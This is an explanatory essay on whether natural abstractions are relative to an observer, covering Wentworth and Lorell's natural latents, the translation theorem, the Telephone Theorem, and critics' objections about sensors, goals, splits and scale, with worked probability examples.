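# Whether natural abstractions are relative to an observer's scale, interests and available data

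## What natural abstractions are and why they might depend on the observer

A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different kinds of mind would come to use, because the structure of the world favours it. The standard example is a gas. Nobody has ever had a complete description of a flask of gas, which would give the position and velocity of each of its roughly 10^23 molecules. But an engineer who knows only the gas's pressure, volume and temperature can predict how hard it will push on a piston and how it will respond to heating.

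Physicists call the complete list of positions and velocities the microstate of the gas. A macrostate is a class of microstates that an observer treats as one. For example, all microstates with the same pressure, volume and temperature make up one macrostate, wherever the individual molecules are. An observer is any system, living or artificial, that takes in data and models the world. A summary is a rule that turns a microstate into a few numbers and discards the rest. An abstraction is any such summary, whether of a gas, a tree or a national economy.

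So few numbers are enough because the motion of the molecules is chaotic. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher whose work is the main subject here, explains the mechanism in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research. Whenever two molecules collide, any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities multiplies. Suppose that it grows tenfold each time: an observer who starts with twelve correct decimal places has none left after a dozen collisions, and a molecule of air goes through billions of collisions a second. Only the quantities that collisions cannot change remain useful, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. (In an ideal gas these three determine the pressure and the temperature, so it makes no difference which list one uses.) If X stands for everything the observer has measured about the gas now, Y for the state of the gas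 a little later, and s(X) for the summary, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | s(X)).

In words, an observer who remembers every measurement can forecast the later state hardly any better than one who remembers only the summary.

### Wentworth's hypothesis

Wentworth thinks that most of the world resembles the gas in this respect. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposed that the information about a system that is relevant "far away" from it usually takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself. A gear consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. One equation, V = IR, describes how a resistor behaves in a circuit, whatever its molecules are doing. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls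 about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

"Far away" here can mean distant in space, later in time, or affected by the system only through a chain of intermediate steps. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes this as a series of nested shells around the system, where anything inside a shell can influence the outside only through that shell. Noise wipes out most of the detail along the way, leaving the summary. His example is a water bottle. It contains around a mole of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid.

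The hypothesis has three parts, which Wentworth names as follows:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

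He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, he suggested simulating a realistic system in detail, working out what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether that information is small and whether a person would recognise it. He thinks convergence is more a question for mathematics, although experiments would be needed to find out which theorems are worth proving. One possible experiment is to train an AI system in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then look for those abstractions inside the AI system.

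AI alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people mostly value abstract things such as trees, cars and other people, so an AI system with the same concepts would be much easier to instruct and inspect. If the hypothesis is false, an AI system may think in terms that nobody recognises. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth interprets the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting this outcome.

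One argument for the hypothesis comes from how children learn words. Wentworth points out in the AXRP interview that a child can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Yet an image of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and every way of sorting those forms into apples and non-apples is a possible meaning of the word. A learner who considered all these meanings equally likely would need an impossible number of labelled pictures. Something must therefore have reduced the possible meanings to a short list before the child heard the word, and Wentworth suggests that this list consists of the natural abstractions in the child's surroundings. The argument is good evidence that people share a short list, but weaker evidence about where the list comes from, because children also have similar eyes, brains and needs.

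### The objection

The same doubt applies to the hypothesis as a whole. Distance is measured from some location, information is relevant to some question, and every observer works from the readings of its own senses or instruments, not from the microstate. Critics therefore ask which observer's location, questions and measurements the hypothesis assumes.

Scale, interests and available data can each make a difference. A person who drops a sugar cube into water can treat the concentration of sugar as a smooth quantity that falls off with distance. For the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar, the same quantity is extremely noisy because the bacterium is so small, so it has to follow the trend over time to learn whether it is heading the right way. Knowing the pressure of a gas is little help to somebody who wants to locate one molecule in it. An observer with a black-and-white camera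 has no readings from which to form the idea of blue.

Wentworth's claims about observers have varied in strength. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked which kinds of agent the hypothesis was supposed to cover, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet cover this. In *The Plan* he is much firmer, at least about the gas. He says its few parameters sum up everything that can be predicted, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Even this claim places a condition on the observer, because the argument from chaos requires the observer to be at least slightly uncertain about where the molecules start. The condition is weak, and Wentworth thinks any real observer of a real gas would meet it, but whether that settles the matter for the gas is disputed.

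In a conversation that Martín Soto (2024) published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto asked Wentworth whether anyone had written about how natural abstractions depend on an observer's goals, and Wentworth knew of nothing. They agreed that an observer's senses determine which macrostates it can tell apart, and that a natural abstraction is a good summary of those macrostates, so an observer with different senses may have different natural abstractions. But Wentworth argued that capable observers would largely overcome the difference, for instance by building instruments.

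Later that year, *Abstractions are not Natural* turned the point into a general challenge. It argued that two systems should be expected to share abstractions only if they have similar sensors, surroundings and goals, and were shaped by similar pressures and physical limits. If the hypothesis requires close similarity in all four, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. In a February 2026 essay, Margot Stakenborg drew on the philosophy of physics to argue that even the textbook account of heat in terms of molecules involves choices that the physics leaves open. She also argued that today's AI systems resemble one another because they learn from data gathered by humans at a human scale.

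### Three claims that need separate answers

The two sides of this debate often answer different questions. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, defenders of the hypothesis readily granted that many systems do not share abstractions, but did not count this as evidence against it. That makes sense only if they were defending something other than convergence in the plain sense of the word. One might defend at least three claims, and each needs different evidence.

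The first claim is that natural abstractions exist. An observer's observables are the variables it can measure and tries to predict. Once these are divided into parts, such as the state of a gas now and its state a minute from now, it is a matter of fact which summaries contain the information that one part gives about the other. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to make this exact, and *Natural Latents* introduces them as summaries of "all and only" that information. Natural abstractions can exist in this sense even if everything in the objection is true. Speed is similar, since a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, but neither means anything until someone says what it is relative to.

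Default use is the claim that different observers end up with the same abstractions without trying to match each other. It is stronger than existence and does not follow from it. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a comparison with general relativity, which may well be the correct way to think about gravity, although plenty of intelligent agents will never believe it. Some have no interest in gravity, some were born before the necessary mathematics existed, and some have goals for which Newton's theory is good enough.

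Agreement between observers also does not by itself show that a structure in the world produced it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, uses an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but nearly the same shape, because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. Squid hunt in the same water and look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on a backbone, which squid lack. Two minds might likewise agree about what an apple is because they had similar data and were under similar pressures, while a third mind, built differently, might not agree. Agreement is strong evidence for the hypothesis only when the observers differ in the ways that the critics think important.

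The remaining claim, learnability, is that a capable observer can learn an abstraction that another observer uses, even if it would never have formed it on its own. This may be enough for some of the practical hopes behind the hypothesis. For example, an engineer who inspects an AI system needs to be able to recognise its concepts, but doesn't need to have used them before.

Wentworth's considered view, given in his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, is that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A weak or specialised agent uses a subset that depends on its senses and goals. An agent with strong and general abilities can use nearly all of them, picking up new ones as needed. Of the three claims, he therefore asserts existence without reservation, learnability for capable agents, and default use only for agents that are capable and general enough.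 He accepts that it would count against him if such agents failed to converge when their goals or constraints differed.

Colour blindness shows how default use can fail while the other two claims hold. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Some colour-blind people lack the long-wavelength kind. Suppose that, in an eye with all three, a ripe strawberry produces the readings 60, 20 and 5, and the leaf beside it produces 25, 20 and 5. Only the long-wavelength reading differs. An eye without that receptor gets 20 and 5 from both, so its owner can't tell the strawberry from the leaf by reasoning about those readings.

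Redness is a useful summary for an observer with three readings, because different patches of the same strawberry agree in it and it predicts whether the fruit is ripe. No summary of two readings can do this job. Both of these are facts, so existence holds for both observers. Default use fails, because a colour-blind person sorting fruit by sight alone would not arrive at the same category. But the colour-blind person can learn it. Other people sort fruit consistently, so they are evidently tracking something, and a piece of red glass will show what it is. Through the glass, the strawberry stays fairly bright and the leaf goes dark, and two kinds of receptor can register a difference in brightness. The person learns the category and its uses, presumably without the experience of seeing red, but the hypothesis concerns only which information a mind uses.

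This is an easy case of learning, however, because the colour-blind person lives among people who already have the word "red", speaks their language, shares most of their interests and has the same kind of brain. An observer without such teachers might never discover that the distinction exists.

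## What the translation theorem assumes about the observers

A colour-blind person can learn the category "red" from people who already have it. In their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to work out when two observers can be certain in advance that concepts can be translated between them in this way, whatever concepts each uses. It is not enough for the observers to be equally good at predicting the world, because two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything anybody could observe and still have quite different internal structures, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add conditions on the internal structure, and prove that one observer's concept must then be recoverable from the other's model.

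### Mediation and redundancy

The paper describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observables and also latents, which the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The observables come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these as separate places or moments, although the mathematics does not require it. For example, X₁ might be the first 500 rolls of a loaded die and X₂ the next 500. The die's bias would be a latent.

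Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent of each other for anyone who knows the latent. In symbols, a latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).

An observer who does not know how the die is loaded, and sees many sixes in the first half of the rolls, will expect many in the second half too, while one who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second half from the first.

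Redundancy is the condition that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. A latent R is redundant if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The paper's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bicycle. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The bias of the die comes close, because both halves give about the same estimate of it. The temperature of a gas also comes close if the parts are well-separated regions.

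Since most real examples meet the conditions only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information that the parts still give about each other once an agent knows the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty an agent still has about the latent after seeing only one part.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

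Suppose Alice has a redundant latent R, and Bob has a latent L that mediates between the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. The paper's first theorem is that L determines R. If it did not, Bob could, for example, know L exactly and still think R equally likely to be 0 or 1. He could work out R from either X₁ or X₂ alone. But the two parts are independent given L, so the two answers would be like separate coin tosses and would disagree half the time. This is impossible because both answers are R, so L must determine R.

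When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

uncertainty about R given L ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is approximately redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

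An observer who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of the possibilities, and the uncertainty for each is roughly one bit.

If the redundancy error counts once for each batch, the theorem implies that somebody who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two errors applies and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. No similar limit holds in the other direction, because somebody who knows only that heads came up more often cannot tell whether the bias was 0.55 or 0.95.

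A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each can work out the other's, so the two latents contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this gives many kinds of mind a reason to use natural latents. A system with limited bandwidth should favour the smallest variable that is enough to make the predictions, and a system that cannot rely on any single input should favour information available from several. The paper presents this argument for default use as an intuition, and its proofs are about translation.

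### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, and that Alice knows nothing else about Bob's. She can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he has, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows directly from the first theorem. For the other half, X₁ is itself a mediator, because somebody who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use the raw data in either one as his latent. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also needs the assumption that her latent mediates, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Natural Latents*. Without it, a latent that always has the value 7 would count as translatable, since it is a function of everything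 Bob could possibly use, even though it is useless.

The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's. Bob's latent may also contain far more, and recovering Alice's from it may take an impractical amount of computation.

Also, not every pair of observables has a natural latent. If X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, all four combinations of toss and record can occur, so there is no fact that each part alone reveals with certainty. An empty latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Using the toss as the latent explains all of it, but somebody who sees only the record is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss. An exact natural latent exists only when each part alone determines some fact with certainty and the parts are independent given that fact. A reader commenting on an earlier post on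 *Natural Latents* described it as an open question which environments and agents give rise to many of them.

A looser definition covers latents that neither part reveals exactly. Suppose a room's temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Someone who has looked at either the mirror or the person's skin learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, but neither gives the temperature in degrees. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued that wherever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one also exists. Here the strict latent would be whether the temperature is in the range at which the mirror fogs up, provided that the skin reacts at about the same point.

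Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof. A year later Lorell, working with language models, produced a new, machine-checked one, which he announced in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026). The new proof shows that the total error of the strict latent is at most 1771 times that of the looser one. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, so a looser latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict one with an error below 0.1 bits. The translation theorem can therefore apply to observers with imprecise concepts, as long as their errors are very small. The new proof still assumes a given division into parts.

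### Differences in sensors, data and goals

The theorem makes three assumptions about the observers:

- They assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on the split, which is the way the observables divide into parts.
- Each has a latent that mediates between those parts.

The mediation only has to hold within each agent's own model. Each model must imply that the parts are independent given its latents, and both models must make the same predictions, but Alice and Bob can be wrong about the independence.

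A difference in sensors breaks the assumption that both agents assign the same probabilities. Somebody without long-wavelength receptors gets no readings from them and may have no opinion about what those readings would be. The theorem can still apply to the observations the agents share, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything that either agent observes. Two people who share medium- and short-wavelength readings can have translatable latents over those, but the theorem guarantees nothing about redness. One reader of the August 2025 proof suggested listing, for each latent, every set of observations that reveals it, which would show which latents are available to agents whose observations only partly overlap.

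Observers with identical sensors may also disagree because they have seen different data. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that even when two observers' predictions are close, their natural latents need not be. Their example is a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

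For Alice, the message is a natural latent containing a million bits of information. For Bob, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the distance between two sets of predictions, is only about 50 bits in either direction, so about 50 bits of evidence would move one agent to the other's view.

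Fifty bits is tiny compared with a million, but Alice and Bob very confidently hold opposite beliefs, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the two observers' predictions are intuitively very different. A single use of the channel would also show which observer is right, because a million matching bits could hardly be a coincidence. The example is weak evidence that observers with similar experience will have different abstractions, but better evidence that a little new data can completely change which latents are natural for an observer. One reader defended this result, arguing that a short scientific paper can overturn a whole field's understanding of how the brain works.

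Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this by constructing a latent that changes less between the two agents. To build it, an agent makes a random new copy of each part, based on its predictions of that part from the others. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent would tell them about the channel, although they still disagree about which values are likely. The general limit on the disagreement gets worse as the number of parts increases, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. *Natural Latents* adds that another version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs in place of probabilities, does tolerate approximate agreement. Both agents in that version still start from the same data.

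Differences in goals tend to break the assumption about mediation. Suppose Alice keeps track of the bias of Carol's coin, while Bob bets on it and only wants to know which side is more likely. His latent, the more likely side, does not mediate between the two batches of flips. If he knows that the coin favours heads and then sees 950 heads in the first batch, he should expect many more heads in the second than he did before. His latent leaves part of the connection between the batches unexplained, but he has no use for that part. Alice can work out Bob's latent from hers, but he can't work out hers from his. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents whose latents explain everything the two parts of the data have in common.

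### One world, two splits

Two observers with the same sensors, data and predictions, whose latents both mediate, can still fail to share an abstraction if they divide the world differently. For example, suppose two rooms each have a door and a lamp, and one switch turns both lamps on or off together. The bit T is 1 if the lamps are on, a is 1 if the first room's door is open, and b is 1 if the second room's door is open. The three bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

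Observer one divides the world by room, into (T, a) and (T, b). Either part is enough to determine T, so T is redundant. Given T, only the two doors remain uncertain, and they are independent, so T also mediates between the parts. The natural latent is therefore T, the state of the lamps.

Observer two uses a quantity called T xor a, which is 1 if exactly one of T and a is 1:

| T | a | T xor a |
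|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Observer two divides the world into (T xor a, b) and (T, a). T xor a is redundant because it appears in the first part and can be calculated from the second. Given T xor a, the remaining uncertainty is about b in the first part and T in the second, and these are independent. Observer two's natural latent is therefore T xor a.

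The two latents are independent. As the table shows, the lamps are equally likely to be on or off whether T xor a is 0 or 1, so someone who knows only observer two's latent learns nothing about observer one's. Yet each observer can recover all three bits from the two parts together, and both give each of the eight possible states a probability of 1/8.

This does not refute the theorem, because the observers have not agreed on a split. T xor a fails to mediate over observer one's split, because somebody who knows it can still learn from the lamp in one room whether the lamp in the other is on. Of the three claims about natural abstractions, existence holds for each observer's own split, but default use fails. Learnability holds easily here, because observer two has T among its observables and could start using it as soon as somebody pointed it out.

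Nothing in the probabilities makes T the real feature of this world and T xor a an artificial one. If U stands for T xor a, then U, a and b are also three independent fair bits, and (T, a) contains the same information as (U, a). Observer two's split is therefore equivalent to (U, b) and (U, a), which has the same form as observer one's, with U in place of T. Any reason to prefer T has to come from something other than the probabilities, such as the physical arrangement of the lamps and doors.

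### Whether locality fixes the split

The AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this problem in a 2023 review of Wentworth's theory. They objected that every definition of natural abstractions then available depended on a choice of variables, and that a simple change of variables could completely alter the result. In their example, two particles on a line are always either both to the right of zero or both to the left. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so this information is redundant.

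A physicist might equally well describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If the particles are at 3 and 5, the centre is at 4 and the distance is 2. If they are at −5 and −3, the centre is at −4 and the distance is again 2. Only the centre now shows which side the particles are on, so the redundancy has disappeared. Physicists use both descriptions, and the critics saw no general way to decide which was right.

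Wentworth replied that the physical world provides a strongly preferred way to divide it up. Because causes act locally, it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a unit, and not to use variables that mix the states of five regions far apart. He added that an evolving organism's sensory input generally won't arrive mixed like this either. People can still describe each region in many ways, but he argued that this makes no difference to the abstractions.

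He is right about descriptions within a region. Mediation and redundancy depend only on the information in each part, so any reversible relabelling of a single part leaves the natural latents unchanged. In the lamp example, T remains the natural latent over the two rooms even if the first room is described by T xor a and a instead of T and a. Observer two gets a different answer only by combining T xor a, a fact about the first room, with the door of the second. The first room then contributes to both parts. Locality rules out this split, because a division by place has to put each room entirely in one part.

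One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical. He answered that a description by centre of mass is very reasonable, so Wentworth must have a narrower idea of "reasonable" than physicists do. He also pointed out that a series of small changes, each mixing only neighbouring regions, can add up to one that mixes many regions. A rule that allows every local change may therefore allow the changes it was meant to exclude. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have a similar problem choosing variables, and several of them also look to spatial locality for a solution.

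Whether the centre of mass is a local description depends on the size of the parts. If the parts are a bottle of water and the table under it, two atoms in the water belong to the same part, and replacing their positions with their centre of mass and the distance between them does no harm. If each atom is a separate part, the same replacement mixes two parts and can destroy the redundancy between them.

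Wentworth's point about sensory input is plausible for animals, because different receptors in the eye and skin respond to different places. It is less plausible for artificial observers. Each raw reading from a magnetic resonance scanner, for example, combines signals from an entire slice of the patient's body, and software has to convert the readings into a picture. An AI system that worked with the raw readings would begin with parts that do not correspond to individual places. It could do the same conversion if it had a reason to, so the example counts more against the claim that observers divide the world by place by default than against the claim that they can learn to.

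Later work still depends on dividing the observables into parts. *Natural Latents* assumes that the agents can agree, or will converge, on some way to do this, and does not derive the division from locality or anything else. As the discussion of *Natural Latents* showed, the requirement is a little weaker than it looks. Alice and Bob may divide most of the world differently, as long as they share at least two parts, Bob's latent mediates between those two, and Alice's latent can be worked out from either one.

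Locality also doesn't specify how large the parts should be: a region of space could be a cubic millimetre or a cubic kilometre, and a period of time could be a second or a century. The size can determine whether a natural latent exists. In the example of Carol's coin, suppose the latent is which side the coin favours. If the parts are batches of 1000 flips, an observer who has seen one part has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the latent on average. If the parts are single flips, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, because one head makes it only 75% likely that the coin favours heads. For the same coin and flips, the latent is therefore close to redundant only when the parts are large.

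For 1000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as the two parts, because this probably gives much smaller errors than treating every roll separately. A mathematician can choose whichever size of part gives the better result, but an observer may have less choice because its body and instruments limit how much it can take in at once.

The same issue affects everyday categories. "Dog" is redundant across large parts of the animal, such as a paw and an ear, or two cells that each contain its DNA, but not across single atoms, because an atom from a dog could just as well have come from a cat. Requiring only that most random samples of, for example, 2% of the atoms reveal the animal would not by itself guarantee a natural latent, because it is possible to construct systems in which any 2% of the variables reveal a fact and any smaller sample reveals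 nothing about it.

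## Distance and size

Before he and Lorell developed natural latents, Wentworth defined abstraction in terms of distance. In *Why is abstraction useful?* (2020), he required a summary to keep whatever is relevant "far away". The formula is the same as for the gas, except that it is exact and covers everything at a distance. A summary s(X) of a region X is a good abstraction when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | s(X)) for every Y far away from X.

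A star pulls on its distant neighbours almost exactly as it would if all its mass sat at one point, so an astronomer studying those neighbours needs to know only the star's total mass and centre of mass. Similarly, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip knowing only the choice of highway and the rough arrival time, without knowing which San Francisco streets the car will take.

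Wentworth explained in *Public Static* that he brought distance into the definition because every summary answers some questions about a system, so any summary would pass if people could choose the questions after seeing it. A list of house numbers would be a perfect model of a town for somebody who asked only about house numbers. Distance fixes the questions in advance, but somebody still has to decide what counts as near. In the slides of his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable simply comes with a set of "nearby" ones.

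The natural unit of distance from a star is the star's own radius. The arrangement of the star's mass affects its gravity less with distance. Relative to the pull of the total mass, this effect shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance grows, so it is at most about 1% at ten radii and 0.01% at a hundred. The same goes for planets. The Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the International Space Station's orbit by about five degrees a day, so engineers have to allow for it, but an astronomer calculating the Earth's effect on Mars can treat the Earth as a point.

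### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's main result about distance is the Telephone Theorem, which he named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the versions that successive players hear, each of which depends only on the one before. The argument in *The Telephone Theorem* has three steps:

- No player can add information about M₀ that the previous player lacked, so the information that Mₙ gives about M₀ never rises as n grows.
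- It cannot fall below zero either, so it must settle towards some limit.
- Close to the limit each further player loses almost nothing, so whatever information remains is information that the players pass on almost perfectly.

Information is gradually lost if each player passes it on imperfectly. Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin toss, and each player has a 10% chance of reversing it. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the toss, but the tenth has only 0.008.

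Information passes perfectly from one version to the next only if some feature of the first always equals some feature of the second. In the party game, that feature might be the length of the message. Leon Lang, one of the critics who reviewed Wentworth's theory in 2023, gives an exact condition in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Two successive versions contain equal information about M₀ if and only if, whenever the two can occur together, both lead to the same beliefs about M₀.

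In a physical system, the layers of matter between an object and an observer take the place of the players. In Wentworth's example, someone tries to work out a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The air is cooler than the toaster, but the observer can correct for the difference if it is predictable. Small, unpredictable air currents, however, destroy information. He later argued in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, picks out the same summaries as distance does.

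A correlation that shrinks by the same fraction at each step has a characteristic length. In the coin example, the correlation between the toss and the nth version is 0.8ⁿ. If the versions were layers of matter, each of thickness d, the correlation at distance r would be 0.8^(r/d), or exp(−r/L), where L is about 4.5d. Physicists call L the correlation length, the distance over which a correlation falls to about 37% of its original value.

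The theorem describes what information remains at the end of an infinitely long chain. Every observer there finds the same information, but there may be none left, as in the coin example. Real observers are a finite distance away, and what they can detect depends on how that distance compares with L.

### Two patterns in one field

Suppose that the moisture of the soil in a large plain is the sum of two independent patterns. Roots and pebbles cause a fine pattern, with a correlation length of 1 centimetre. Slopes and rainfall cause a broad one, with a correlation length of 1 kilometre. An observer has measured both patterns at one spot and wants to predict the moisture somewhere else. The correlation between the two places is exp(−r/L) for each pattern:

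| Distance r | Fine pattern (L = 1 cm) | Broad pattern (L = 1 km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.90 | 0.999999 |
| 10 cm | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |
| 10 km | 0 (to over 400,000 decimal places) | 0.00005 |

Both patterns are worth remembering at 1 millimetre, only the broad one at 10 centimetres, and neither at 10 kilometres. The broad pattern at 10 kilometres is exactly as faint as the fine one at 10 centimetres, because the formula depends only on the ratio of r to L. Ten centimetres is therefore far away for the fine pattern and very close for the broad one, and the definition of abstraction does not specify which of the two lengths to use.

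A defender of natural abstractions can reply that these observers do not contradict each other. The first keeps both patterns, the second keeps one of them, and the third keeps neither. This fits Wentworth's view that observers use different subsets of one set of abstractions. In their review, *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running away from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction, but noise washes out the motion of each hair before it can affect the mouse. A flea in the cat's fur would have more reason to care about the hairs.

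Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) proved in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that this nesting holds along a single chain. Suppose an observer has data from one end of the chain and reduces them to the smallest summary that is enough to estimate some other link as well as possible. The summary for a distant link is always a function of the summary for a nearer one, because the nearer link lies in between and the data can only bear on the distant link through what they reveal about the nearer one.

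Their example comes from cosmology. The Planck satellite collected about 10¹² numbers. Astronomers reduced these to sky maps of about 10⁹ numbers, then to a map of the radiation left over from the early universe (10⁸), then to a description of how strongly that radiation varies at each scale (10⁴), and finally to about ten properties of the universe as a whole, such as the density of dark matter. Each step used only the results of the one before.

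Lin and colleagues' theorem also helps with a gap that Lang pointed out in the discussion of *The Telephone Theorem*. Wentworth's proof fixes what is predicted and varies the source of the data. But to justify discarding details of a nearby object, one has to fix the data and vary what is predicted, as Lin and colleagues do. Their theorem shows that the summaries nest, but not how much an observer can discard.

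An exact summary may discard nothing. At 10 centimetres the fine pattern still has a correlation of 0.00005, so the best possible prediction would use it. An observer ignores the pattern once it is too faint to be worth including, and the distance at which that happens depends on how much the observer can remember and how accurate it needs to be.

### Where the nesting fails

When memory is limited, the summaries kept for two different distances need not contain one another. Suppose the fine pattern varies ten times as much as the broad one, and an observer can store only one number. The best number to keep for a prediction 1 millimetre away is the prediction itself, and about 99% of its variance comes from the fine pattern. For a prediction 10 centimetres away, practically all of the variance comes from the broad pattern. The correlation between the two numbers is only 0.11, so an observer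 who has kept one of them can barely guess the other.

Information can also leave an object by more than one route. A person near Wentworth's toaster can feel its warmth, while a person watching the electricity meter outside learns how much current it draws. The second observer may be farther away and still know something about the toaster that the first does not. The theorem of Lin and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the air and the wiring are separate chains. Wentworth notes that one can apply the Telephone Theorem to any sequence of nested layers, but different sequences can give different answers.

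Another problem arises when the observers start from regions of different size. A beetle senses the moisture at the point where it stands, while a tractor's instrument averages it over a square metre. The fine pattern's wet and dry spots nearly cancel over that area, so its average varies only about one fortieth as much as the pattern itself. The beetle's and the tractor's readings of the fine pattern have a correlation of about 0.025, so each is almost useless for working out the other. Their readings of the broad pattern, however, are practically identical.

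Observers of different sizes should therefore share summaries of patterns that are much larger than both of them. For smaller patterns, the smaller observer can work out the larger one's summary more easily than the reverse. The beetle could walk all over the square metre and calculate the tractor's average, but the tractor could not calculate the beetle's reading from that average.

Sometimes only a large observer can use the information. *The Telephone Theorem* includes an example in which somebody cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and repeats this with every copy. If every cut adds a random error of about 1 millimetre, a typical string after 20 rounds differs from the original by 4.5 millimetres. But the errors partly cancel across the million or so strings, so their average is off by only 1 millimetre, and it stays that accurate however many rounds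 follow. An observer who can hold only one string gradually loses all useful information about the original, while one who can measure the whole collection keeps most of it.

### Momentum and bacteria

Size can even determine whether a basic quantity of physics is worth tracking. A swimmer who pushes off from the wall of a pool glides for several metres, so predicting where the swimmer will be in a second requires knowing their momentum (mass times velocity) as well as their position.

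The physicist Edward Purcell worked out the same case for a bacterium in *Life at Low Reynolds Number* (1977). A bacterium swims at about 30 micrometres a second. If it stops swimming, it coasts for about 0.1 angstroms, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom, and comes to rest in about 0.6 microseconds. Its motion at any moment depends only on the forces acting on it at that moment, so its momentum is useless for predicting its motion more than a few microseconds ahead.

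The Reynolds number measures the difference between the two cases. For a body of length L moving at speed V through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity η, it is

Re = ρVL/η.

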